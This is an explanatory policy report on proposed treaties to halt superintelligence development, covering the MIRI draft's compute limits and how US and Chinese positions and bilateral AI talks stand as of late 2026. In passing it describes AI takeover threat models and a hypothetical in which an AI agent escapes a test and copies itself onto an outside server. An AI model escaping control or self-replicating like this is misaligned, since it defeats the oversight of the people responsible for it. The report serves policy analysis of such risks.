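# How proposed superintelligence treaties deal with United States and Chinese participation

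## What would a superintelligence treaty do, and why does it matter who joins?

A superintelligence treaty is a proposed international agreement under which states would halt or cap the development of artificial intelligence far more capable than people. No such treaty is in force, but several groups have published drafts. The difficulty for all of them is that the United States and China lead the world in AI, and neither government has accepted binding limits on it.

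Superintelligence (ASI) means AI substantially more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems at a given time, and the work of building them. Many researchers expect an intermediate stage, artificial general intelligence (AGI), at which AI would match humans at all cognitive tasks without surpassing them.

The case for a treaty starts with how companies build AI models. An automated process adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Nobody can reliably tell from the weights what goals a model has, or set those goals by hand. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are therefore not on track to solve the alignment problem (making a very capable AI pursue the goals people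 intend) before somebody builds a superintelligence. They think a misaligned superintelligence could permanently take control from humanity and plausibly cause human extinction, on purpose or as a side effect.

They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. Although this is a minority, they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction far exceeds the risks that governments accept elsewhere, for instance in the nuclear industry.

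Some people who take the danger seriously prefer alternatives to a halt, such as having governments license AI development, running a joint international project, or having one country race ahead while slowing its opponents. Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would give up useful capabilities and the American lead, burden industry and financial markets, and risk leaking secrets to inspectors.

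### What the drafts would limit

The MIRI agreement is a November 2025 text by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the book draft), went online with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two texts differ in how they would govern the treaty, but their main numerical limits are the same.

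Both drafts mainly limit compute, the computing power that developers use to build or run AI. They measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that the run takes. The limits are very large numbers, such as 10^24, which is a 1 followed by 24 zeros.

| Training run | Rule in the drafts |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Report in advance, with monitoring |
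| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |

Without the rule in the last row, a company could keep improving an existing model. *If Anyone Builds It* counts any new training of a model that predates the treaty as this kind of further training.

These limits are well below the compute used to train frontier models. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so developers could not repeat even that run. People could keep using current AI applications, but developers could not train stronger successors.

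A limit on training does little if nobody can detect the training, so the drafts also control chips. They measure computing capacity in H100-equivalents, where one equals the capacity of an Nvidia H100, a chip designed for AI work. Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared site that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would not affect most households. MIRI compares a cluster this size to one at a well-funded university lab.

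*If Anyone Builds It* rates one H100 at 990 trillion operations per second. At that rate, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and longer in practice because training rarely uses a chip's full capacity. They would pass 10^22 FLOP in a little over a week. The 16-chip rule therefore makes a banned run in an undeclared building very slow, but it would not by itself catch a smaller run that somebody failed to report.

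Fixed limits also become less effective over time, because better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations. The MIRI agreement therefore allows for changes to the thresholds and restricts research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or hinder verification, the means by which states establish that others are keeping an agreement. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their scheme would be technically sufficient if states adopted it at once, but warned that further progress could weaken it.

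### How a treaty comes to bind a state

Governments first negotiate a text and sign it, which mostly expresses an intent to join. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but is not yet bound by its specific duties.

Ratification is the formal act by which a signatory accepts those duties. An American president can ratify a treaty only with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. In China, the Standing Committee of the national legislature, the National People's Congress, decides whether to ratify.

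Even then, the treaty may not yet bind anyone, because it must first enter into force. This usually happens once a specified group or number of states has ratified it, which can take years. The United States and the Soviet Union signed START, a treaty cutting their long-range nuclear weapons, in 1991, but it did not enter into force until 1994.

Once a treaty enters into force, it binds the states that have ratified it, which are called parties. Under the Vienna Convention, it creates no obligations for a non-party without that state's consent. The United Nations Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, but the United States and China each hold a veto there, so the Council cannot bind either of them against its will.

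Parties can still agree among themselves on how to treat outsiders. The book draft would deny non-parties the AI chips and chip-making capacity that could lead to unsupervised development of superintelligence. The MIRI agreement lists sanctions and, as a last resort, narrow cyber or military action against a project to build superintelligence. Such measures can make staying out less attractive, but they do not make a state a party to the treaty.

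### Free riders and single outsiders

Because joining is voluntary, a state may prefer to stay out and benefit from other states' restraint without restraining itself. This is called free riding.

Suppose each country that joins a treaty and holds back gives every country, including itself, a benefit *b* but loses *c*, which is larger than *b*. With *n* members, each member gains *nb* − *c* while each outsider gains *nb*. A member that leaves gives up *b* but avoids losing *c*, so it is better off leaving, even when all countries would be better off if all joined than if none did.

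Every tonne of greenhouse gas that a country avoids emitting helps, whatever its neighbors do, so an agreement among half the world's emitters achieves roughly half as much as a full one. Free riders make such a treaty weaker and more resented, but they do not cancel what its members achieve.

No country could safely stop vaccinating against smallpox until the virus had stopped circulating everywhere, because one remaining outbreak could spread again. Economists call this a weakest-link problem. If a single misaligned superintelligence could kill everyone, preventing one is also a weakest-link problem, and a treaty's value depends on the least restrained country able to build one.

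The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states down, yet India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving. The treaty survived these four exceptions, but *If Anyone Builds It* holds that a superintelligence treaty could not allow even one, because a superintelligence built by a non-signatory would be comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange.

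Free riding also works differently than it does under a climate agreement, where a country that stays out still benefits from everyone else's cuts. If the drafters of a superintelligence treaty are right about the danger, a country that stays out and builds a superintelligence destroys the treaty's benefit for itself as well as for others. But if its leaders doubt the danger, or think they could control what they build, they will see a chance to get ahead while their rivals hold back. Disagreement about the risk can therefore do as much damage as ordinary selfishness.

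A holdout is a state whose refusal to join blocks or weakens a treaty, which gives it bargaining power over the others. A country capable of developing advanced AI has a lot of this power, while one without advanced chips or AI developers has little.

The weakest-link picture leaves out time, because a treaty with gaps may still delay the outcome. Scher and colleagues gave rough estimates of the delay in 2025. If only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcement elsewhere, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years. They add that nobody knows how far today's frontier is from superintelligence.

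### How much weight the two countries carry

The United States has by far the most AI hardware. In *Geopolitics of AI* (October 27, 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. In Taiwan, 何 (2026) reported from the same analysis, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the American share of new compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share rises to about 18% if one counts chips instead of computing power, because China relies more on weaker chips.

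Other estimates of the American advantage in compute differ somewhat. Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 12, 2026), and Parrack put it at nine to one in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (October 29, 2026).

Part of the difficulty is deciding what to count. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, from April 2026, found that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that figure counts chips by owner rather than by location. Smuggling adds further uncertainty. Another Epoch AI estimate from April 2026 put the amount smuggled into China through 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

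That would make China's total about two million H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million, so China would hold around 12%, which fits the customs figure reasonably well.

Even a small share, two million H100-equivalents, is 125,000 times the largest cluster that the drafts would leave unmonitored. At full speed, that many chips would perform 10^24 operations in under ten minutes, although nobody could link them all into one training run. The danger could come from any one country with enough compute, and ten percent of the world's supply may well be enough. A treaty between the United States and China alone would also miss the nearly one-fifth of the world's AI compute that is in other countries.

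Chip supply is even more lopsided. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI, though a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in American data centers. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, China's main alternative, would produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia that year, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. Epoch AI calculates that if smuggling left Huawei with ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, the company would still reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

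The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in hardware. Wang estimates that American laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, lead by six to nine months. On November 27, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may fall behind by up to nine months, citing export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers).

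Some measurements show a smaller gap, but they don't compare the two countries directly. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this lag is a rough proxy for the national gap, though it may be an underestimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 tests, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

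The best single estimate of the American lead over China in late 2026 is probably six to nine months. If American companies stopped now and Chinese companies kept their pace, the Chinese would reach today's American level between June and September 2027. They might take longer, since some of their progress comes from learning from American models. Either way, the lead is short compared with the years START took to enter into force.

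### Routes to participation

The proposals for bringing the two powers in follow five main routes.

- **A bilateral-first design** has the United States and China agree with each other and other states join later, as in the MIRI agreement.
- **Reciprocal unilateral restraint** means that one of the two limits itself without a treaty and invites the other to match it.
- **A coalition of the willing** adopts rules without waiting for all the important states, and in the version called the middle-power agreement its founders are middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with real economic, diplomatic or supply-chain weight.
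- **Ratification rules** set whose ratification brings the treaty into force, so that a state need not bind itself before its rival does.
- **Chip and trade restrictions** on non-parties aim to make staying out cost more than joining.

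## What have the United States and China each said about binding limits?

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China has publicly endorsed a binding cap on frontier AI on any terms. Both have endorsed non-binding texts on AI safety and used their own laws to control AI companies at home, so whether they have accepted any limits depends on what counts as a limit.

Unlike a ratified treaty, a summit declaration or UN General Assembly resolution does not bind states, though it can show what a government is willing to say in public. A domestic law or executive order can place binding limits on companies, sometimes severe ones, but it creates no obligation to other countries, and the government that issued it can often withdraw it at will.

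| Date | Text or vote | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI risks | Joined | Joined |
| March 2024 | UN resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Led | Co-sponsored |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on AI capacity building | Joined consensus | Led |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Declined to sign | Signed |
| Late 2025 | UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems | Against | Not against |
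| Late 2025 | UN resolution on military AI | Against | Not against |
| Late 2025 | UN resolution on autonomous weapons | Against | Abstained |
| February 2026 | UN scientific panel on AI | Against | Not against |
| July 2026 | Agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization | Not a named signatory | Signed |

("Not against" means only that China did not vote no. It may have voted yes, abstained or missed the vote.)

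The July 2026 agreement is the only treaty in the table, and it sets up an organization without limiting anybody's AI.

### The American record under Biden

The Biden administration came closest to a binding rule on frontier AI with an executive order in October 2023. The order required companies to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 FLOP and share the results of their safety tests, but companies that reported could go ahead with the training. The threshold was a hundred times higher than the level at which the MIRI agreement and the book draft would ban training.

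Abroad, the administration used declarations that were not legally binding. In November 2023 the United States, China and 26 other countries joined the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks together. The United States also launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI that year.

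The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI by consensus in March 2024. The United States led the resolution and 123 countries, including China, co-sponsored it, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence*. Its firmest passage called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. This is a limit of sorts on how people use AI, but it does not restrict the size of the models developers can train.

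The American administration that took catastrophic risk most seriously asked companies for information and other governments for cooperation, but even it did not propose that anyone stop AI development.

### What changed in January 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. The following month the United States declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. The statement contained no cap, so the refusal is better evidence of the administration's attitude to international texts on AI than of its view on any particular limit.

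At the UN Security Council on September 24, 2025, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control in global governance of AI", according to the United Nations transcript. Axios (2025) reported the phrase with "and" in place of "in". This changes the meaning slightly, because a government could object to central control while accepting some looser kind of global governance.

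Later US statements ruled out the milder reading. On October 27, the United States told a UN committee in its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025) that efforts to control AI through global bodies were "counterproductive", again using the "and" version. Kratsios dropped the qualifier in New Delhi the next February: "We totally reject global governance of AI." He said such efforts are either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

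The administration also disputes the danger. Shortly before Kratsios addressed the Security Council, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio told it that researchers still did not know how to design AI that would always follow instructions, according to the UN's *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*. Kratsios thanked Bengio and then listed "so-called existential risk" among the ideological fixations that endanger progress. CSIS connects the two positions in *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, reasoning that an administration that doubts large-scale risks from AI sees little that would merit global rules. This doubt is probably the more serious obstacle for the drafters of a superintelligence treaty, because they could move a text out of the UN fairly easily, but no change to the text would satisfy a government that thinks the catastrophe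 is imaginary.

### American votes at the UN

In late 2025 the United States voted against three General Assembly resolutions on military AI, according to the UN's account, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

- **Nuclear command systems:** 118 states voted for and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded that people keep control of these systems, including any that use AI.
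- **Military AI in general:** 167 voted for and 5 against, with 5 abstentions. The resolution set up informal talks in Geneva.
- **Autonomous weapons:** 164 voted for and 6 against, with 7 abstentions. The Assembly encouraged work toward a possible legal instrument on weapons that select and attack targets without a human operator.

The United States, France and the United Kingdom all voted no in the nuclear vote, but in 2022 all three had said that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their votes therefore shouldn't be read as support for letting AI launch missiles. Nuclear-armed states often oppose resolutions on how they should run their arsenals. The US vote on military AI is harder to explain, because the Assembly was only arranging more talks and the only other countries voting no were Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia.

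In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel to assess the impacts and risks of AI. The panel has no regulatory power, but AP (2026) reported that the United States objected strongly and that only the United States and Paraguay voted no.

The most recent vote came on November 25, 2026, when a General Assembly committee approved a Russian draft on AI governance. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) gives the count as 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States objected that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. This vote is much weaker evidence of American hostility to limits, because the European Union, Britain, Canada and Japan also opposed the draft, and the draft concerned the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development. The full Assembly has not yet acted on the draft, but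 was expected to take it up in December, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026).

### Controls at home and the calls for a slowdown

The administration has been less consistent in domestic policy. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's October 2026 article *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* treats the result as licensing in practice.

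The Anthropic episode was a brief binding limit on frontier AI. It affected who could use two finished models but did not stop anyone from training a stronger one.

In September 2026 the heads of several leading American AI companies called for slower development. Trump replied on September 13 that the United States led China, that he wanted to keep it that way and that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump conceded "We can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were raising things that would not happen.

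Trump went further the next day. He said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). He also insisted that he was not playing down the risk, and complained of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers (ABC7 San Francisco, *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk*, 2026). His adviser David Sacks argued instead that companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, 2026). That is true of one company acting alone, but a voluntary slowdown would not restrain a company that refuses, let alone one in China.

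Of these statements, Trump's remark about guardrails comes closest to showing openness to a treaty. But he did not say what the guardrails would be, and he made the remark while insisting on staying ahead of China. Both drafts would stop the two countries at the same time, whichever was ahead.

### Where Congress differs

Some members of Congress want much stricter AI rules than the White House does. Transformer's December 2026 article *The strongest AI bills yet* described three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

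A limit on the growth of capabilities is closer to a cap than anything either government has adopted. But none of these proposals is law, the SAFE AI Act has only one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) described Congress as divided and inactive, and thought major safety legislation or global cooperation was unlikely before a serious incident.

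The bills would also bind only companies subject to American law. A senator could reasonably support one of them and still vote against a treaty that let foreign inspectors into American data centers.

### Does Washington reject all limits?

One US administration required companies to report large training runs, and its successor forced two models off the market. The present administration does not object to binding treaties as such. In an October 2025 statement, the United States dismissed UN control of AI but called compliance with arms control agreements essential and predicted that AI would increase confidence in them.

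US statements also leave some room for agreements between governments. At the Security Council, Kratsios contrasted bureaucratic management with "the prudence and cooperation of statesmen", and the October statement offered to engage with other countries while resisting unnecessary restrictions. Strictly read, the US objections apply to international bodies. They plainly rule out a new international agency with power over American data centers, but they don't obviously rule out a bilateral agreement with China that each side enforced itself.

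The US administration has offered cooperation on innovation and exports, but this is a fairly thin basis for hoping that it would accept binding limits. Nobody in the administration has publicly offered to stop training stronger models if China does the same. Since January 2025, it has rejected international control of AI and any deliberate loss of the US lead, while keeping for itself the power to restrict particular models.

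American policy can also change quickly. The Stimson Center noted that Kratsios's speech to the Security Council differed in tone from earlier American positions. The United States voted for the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but against its successor in 2025. China and everyone else would have reason to doubt a promise that rested on one president's policy.

### What China has proposed

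China's statements have changed less than those of the United States. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles saying that AI should remain under human control and that governments should test systems according to their level of risk. China also opposed exclusive technological blocs and supported discussing an international AI institution within the UN. The principles are not binding, and they include no limit on training or capability.

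In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted China's own resolution, on capacity building (helping poorer countries acquire the skills and infrastructure to use AI). It too was non-binding and passed by consensus. China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, said China proposed it because the gap between developed and developing countries was widening. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* reports that he called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" and, on the same occasion, attacked proposed American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI.

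China followed with the Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. The plan covers infrastructure, data, open-source development and technical standards, and calls for risk assessment and a widely recognized safety framework. China again asked governments to cooperate on testing and did not name a capability level at which development should stop.

At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries, including China, Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). It will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. Xi presented it as an answer to the call of the Global South, the state news agency reported in *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental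 AI cooperation organization* (2026).

The organization's members may still have ratifications to complete. Its stated aims are to promote cooperation and keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and so advance AI's "healthy and orderly development". It could one day host talks on limits, but nothing in those aims would let it refuse permission for a training run. The United States, which has most of the world's AI compute, is not among the members Xinhua names.

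China has binding domestic rules on AI. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public may have to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government. These rules give officials considerable power over what reaches users, but they deal largely with content and public services and do not cap the compute a laboratory may use in training.

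### Loss of control in Chinese statements

Chinese officials have been more willing than the Trump administration to say that people could lose control of AI. In July 2023 China's then UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to halt AI at critical moments. A Chinese standards committee went further in September 2024. Its AI Safety Governance Framework, a voluntary technical document, listed the risk that AI might in future replicate itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans.

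That is close to the danger Scher and colleagues describe. But the committee responded with guidance on research, testing and risk management, and did not recommend that anyone stop building more capable systems.

At the September 2025 Security Council meeting, Ma Zhaoxu, China's executive vice foreign minister, said it was essential to keep AI under human control and called on major countries in particular to prevent an arms race in military AI. He did not mention superintelligence, although Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, had told the same meeting that it was on the horizon.

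A year later, as the American companies were calling for a slowdown, China's minister of state security published an essay naming six principal risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the country's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). This shows how broadly Chinese officials use the idea of AI safety. A government that worries about AI spreading dissent has good reason to control what AI models produce for the public, and it can do so without slowing the laboratories.

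China's foreign ministry responded to the companies on September 14, 2026. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should promote "open and inclusive" development and that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance, according to the state news agency's report *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

The Chinese version is slightly different. *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (曹 and 吴, 2026) reports that Guo objected to people who spread "various threat narratives", which could cover claims about China as well as claims about AI. He did not say outright in either version that China would refuse to slow down. Still, the heads of China's main foreign competitors had just asked for a slower pace, so a government interested in a halt had an easy opportunity to say so that day. Guo responded by criticizing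 the people raising the alarm.

Some prominent Chinese scientists have gone further and joined foreign colleagues in calling for red lines, meaning things no AI system should do, such as copying itself without human approval. Their support may matter inside China, but they do not speak for the government.

### Does support for the UN imply support for a halt?

China's support for UN governance is real and fairly consistent, but it is mostly for a place to negotiate and for wider access to AI. In his 2025 speech, Ma asked for frameworks "based on broad consensus", help for developing countries and an end to "artificially imposed technological barriers", which evidently included American export controls. A government could want all of this while also trying to build superintelligence first.

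China has supported limits on autonomous weapons in general terms but declined to support a particular text. Ma told the Security Council that the world must prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. When the General Assembly voted on a non-binding text about such weapons later that year, China abstained. It may have disliked the wording or wanted a narrower definition, so the abstention does not prove bad faith.

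China prefers to make rules through the UN. If those rules need broad consensus, a few determined governments can delay them, and China also has a Security Council veto. It therefore gives up little by supporting the UN until somebody proposes a rule it dislikes.

China might still accept a halt. The drafts would leave today's AI applications in use, so China could go on sharing them with poorer countries, and its officials have already accepted that people must remain in control. The drafts would also prohibit a laboratory from training its next model if it cannot show that the model will stay under control. Chinese officials have not said what a laboratory should do in that situation. They have so far proposed more testing and more cooperation, and have not said on what terms, if any, they would accept a ban.

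## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on AI risks, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. An American official has also reported a broader agreement on military AI at one meeting, but China's published account of that meeting does not include it. Nothing the two governments have announced would limit the development of AI.

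| Date | What the two sides agreed | Type |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | To hold government talks on AI | Statement |
| May 2024 | One round of talks in Geneva | Communication channel |
| November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | Statement |
| May 2026 | To start new talks on AI safety | Statement |
| September 2026 | A continuing AI dialogue | Communication channel |
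| September 2026 | A channel for AI incidents | Communication channel |
| November 2026 | Sharing methods of testing models before release (expected, US account only) | Exchange of testing practice |
| November 2026 | Human involvement in major military decisions (US account only) | Statement |

None of these agreements limits AI development, which would be a fourth type. The two statements on military decisions would restrict how armed forces use AI, but laboratories could still build models as capable as they liked.

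### The record before 2026

President Biden and President Xi met in Woodside, California, in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would talk about the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round of talks before Biden left office.

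Biden and Xi went further in Lima in November 2024, affirming that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment, which both governments published, did not cover the use of AI to detect an attack or advise a commander, and it gave neither country a way to check whether the other was complying.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and agreed on a trade truce. They announced no agreement on AI safety.

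### New talks in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026 for the first of his three meetings with Xi so far that year. The two leaders agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

Both governments claimed stability after the summit, but they meant different things by it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a relationship of "strategic stability" based on fairness and reciprocity. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and concluded that Washington was advertising deals while Beijing was advertising a doctrine. A promise to talk about AI fits easily into an arrangement like this because neither government has to say what the talks are for.

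Former American officials told Chow that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators said the United States wanted a summit on AI because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. If officials think the same way, each side has a reason to attend and a reason to reveal as little as possible.

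### The September summit in Washington

On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York to prepare for Xi's visit. Trade, critical minerals and AI were on the agenda, according to *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

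Trump and Xi approved a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI that week, along with a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements by the White House and China's State Council (its cabinet), which match closely but differ in three places.

- **The name:** The White House called it the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".
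- **Its status:** The White House said the two countries had established the dialogue, while the State Council said they had agreed on establishing it.
- **The next exchange:** The White House promised one "by November 2026", and the State Council promised one "in November 2026".

"Super intelligence" in the American name is Trump's preferred term for AI of any kind, so the name is not evidence that either government has accepted the danger the treaty drafters describe. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Chinese officials kept writing "artificial intelligence" in their own texts.

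Both announcements mention a "next" exchange, which implies an earlier one. That was probably in New York, where the two teams discussed AI during their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That work could matter if an AI incident looked like an attack, but it is separate from the channel for AI incidents.

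### What Trump and Xi said about guardrails

Trump conceded that "we can put guardrails", but less than two weeks later, at the September summit, he said he was reluctant to add new ones because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi sounded more willing, saying in his opening remarks that the two countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", as quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). But he did not say what either country should give up for this, and a government can endorse human control while believing that its own laboratories already have it.

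Kratsios, the White House science adviser, set a limit on the new talks almost at once. Stan quotes him as writing that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". His earlier objections had left some room for a bilateral agreement, but this time he warned about where bilateral talks might lead, and he seems to have had outcomes such as a treaty in mind.

On September 28, a reporter suggested to China's foreign ministry that the new mechanism reflected the narrower American approach, which focuses on safety and warnings, and asked whether China was changing its position. The spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied that China still wanted the UN to be the main forum, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). He added that China was ready to keep talking to the United States, Xinhua reported. China therefore sees the dialogue as an addition to UN governance, while the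 American government sees it as an alternative.

### What would trigger an alert?

The two governments have not said publicly what would trigger an alert. Stan notes that the White House announcement does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each side would tell the other.

Officials have given some hints. The American proposal in New York was for incidents that threaten national security. Bessent also mentioned AI agents that escape control as an example of a major risk, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026). (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as running programs or using websites.)

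The most detailed Chinese account comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster. In Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, people close to the Chinese negotiators explained that time had been very short in September, so the two sides planned to take up specifics in November. The account listed the questions they could settle:

- what counts as a major risk, and which model behavior counts as a serious loss of control;
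- which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and with what information;
- what happens if a government fails to report one.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly accepted a duty to report, with a penalty for failing to do so. Such a duty would bind them, but it would not limit AI development.

Suppose an American company's agent breaks out of a test and copies itself onto a server in Singapore, and engineers delete it an hour later. The American government might treat this as a contained accident at a private company. Chinese officials might see it as the kind of event the channel is for. Without an agreed threshold for reporting, each government will decide for itself what to report, and will be most tempted to stay silent when the incident is embarrassing or reveals a new capability.

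The practical arrangements are just as uncertain. As of mid-November, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Companies will often learn of an incident before their governments do, so warning the other country quickly also depends on companies promptly telling their own governments.

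### Who leads the dialogue, and did it meet in November?

The announcements do not name leaders for the dialogue. Bessent and He led the September talks, and Bessent has since done most of the explaining on the American side. By contrast, diplomats and national security officials led the delegations in Geneva in 2024.

If Bessent and He lead the dialogue, the people discussing AI safety will also be negotiating over tariffs. This could help, because they have direct access to their leaders and can offer concessions on one subject in return for concessions on another. But it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. For example, a government angry about chip restrictions might cancel a meeting on model testing.

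On November 10 Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The expected exchange did not include a commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

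Asked about guardrails the same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was more cautious. He said there had been conversations at a technical level but "we don't have anything to announce", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). Both statements could be true if Bessent was describing what he hoped to do and Rubio was describing what officials had already done.

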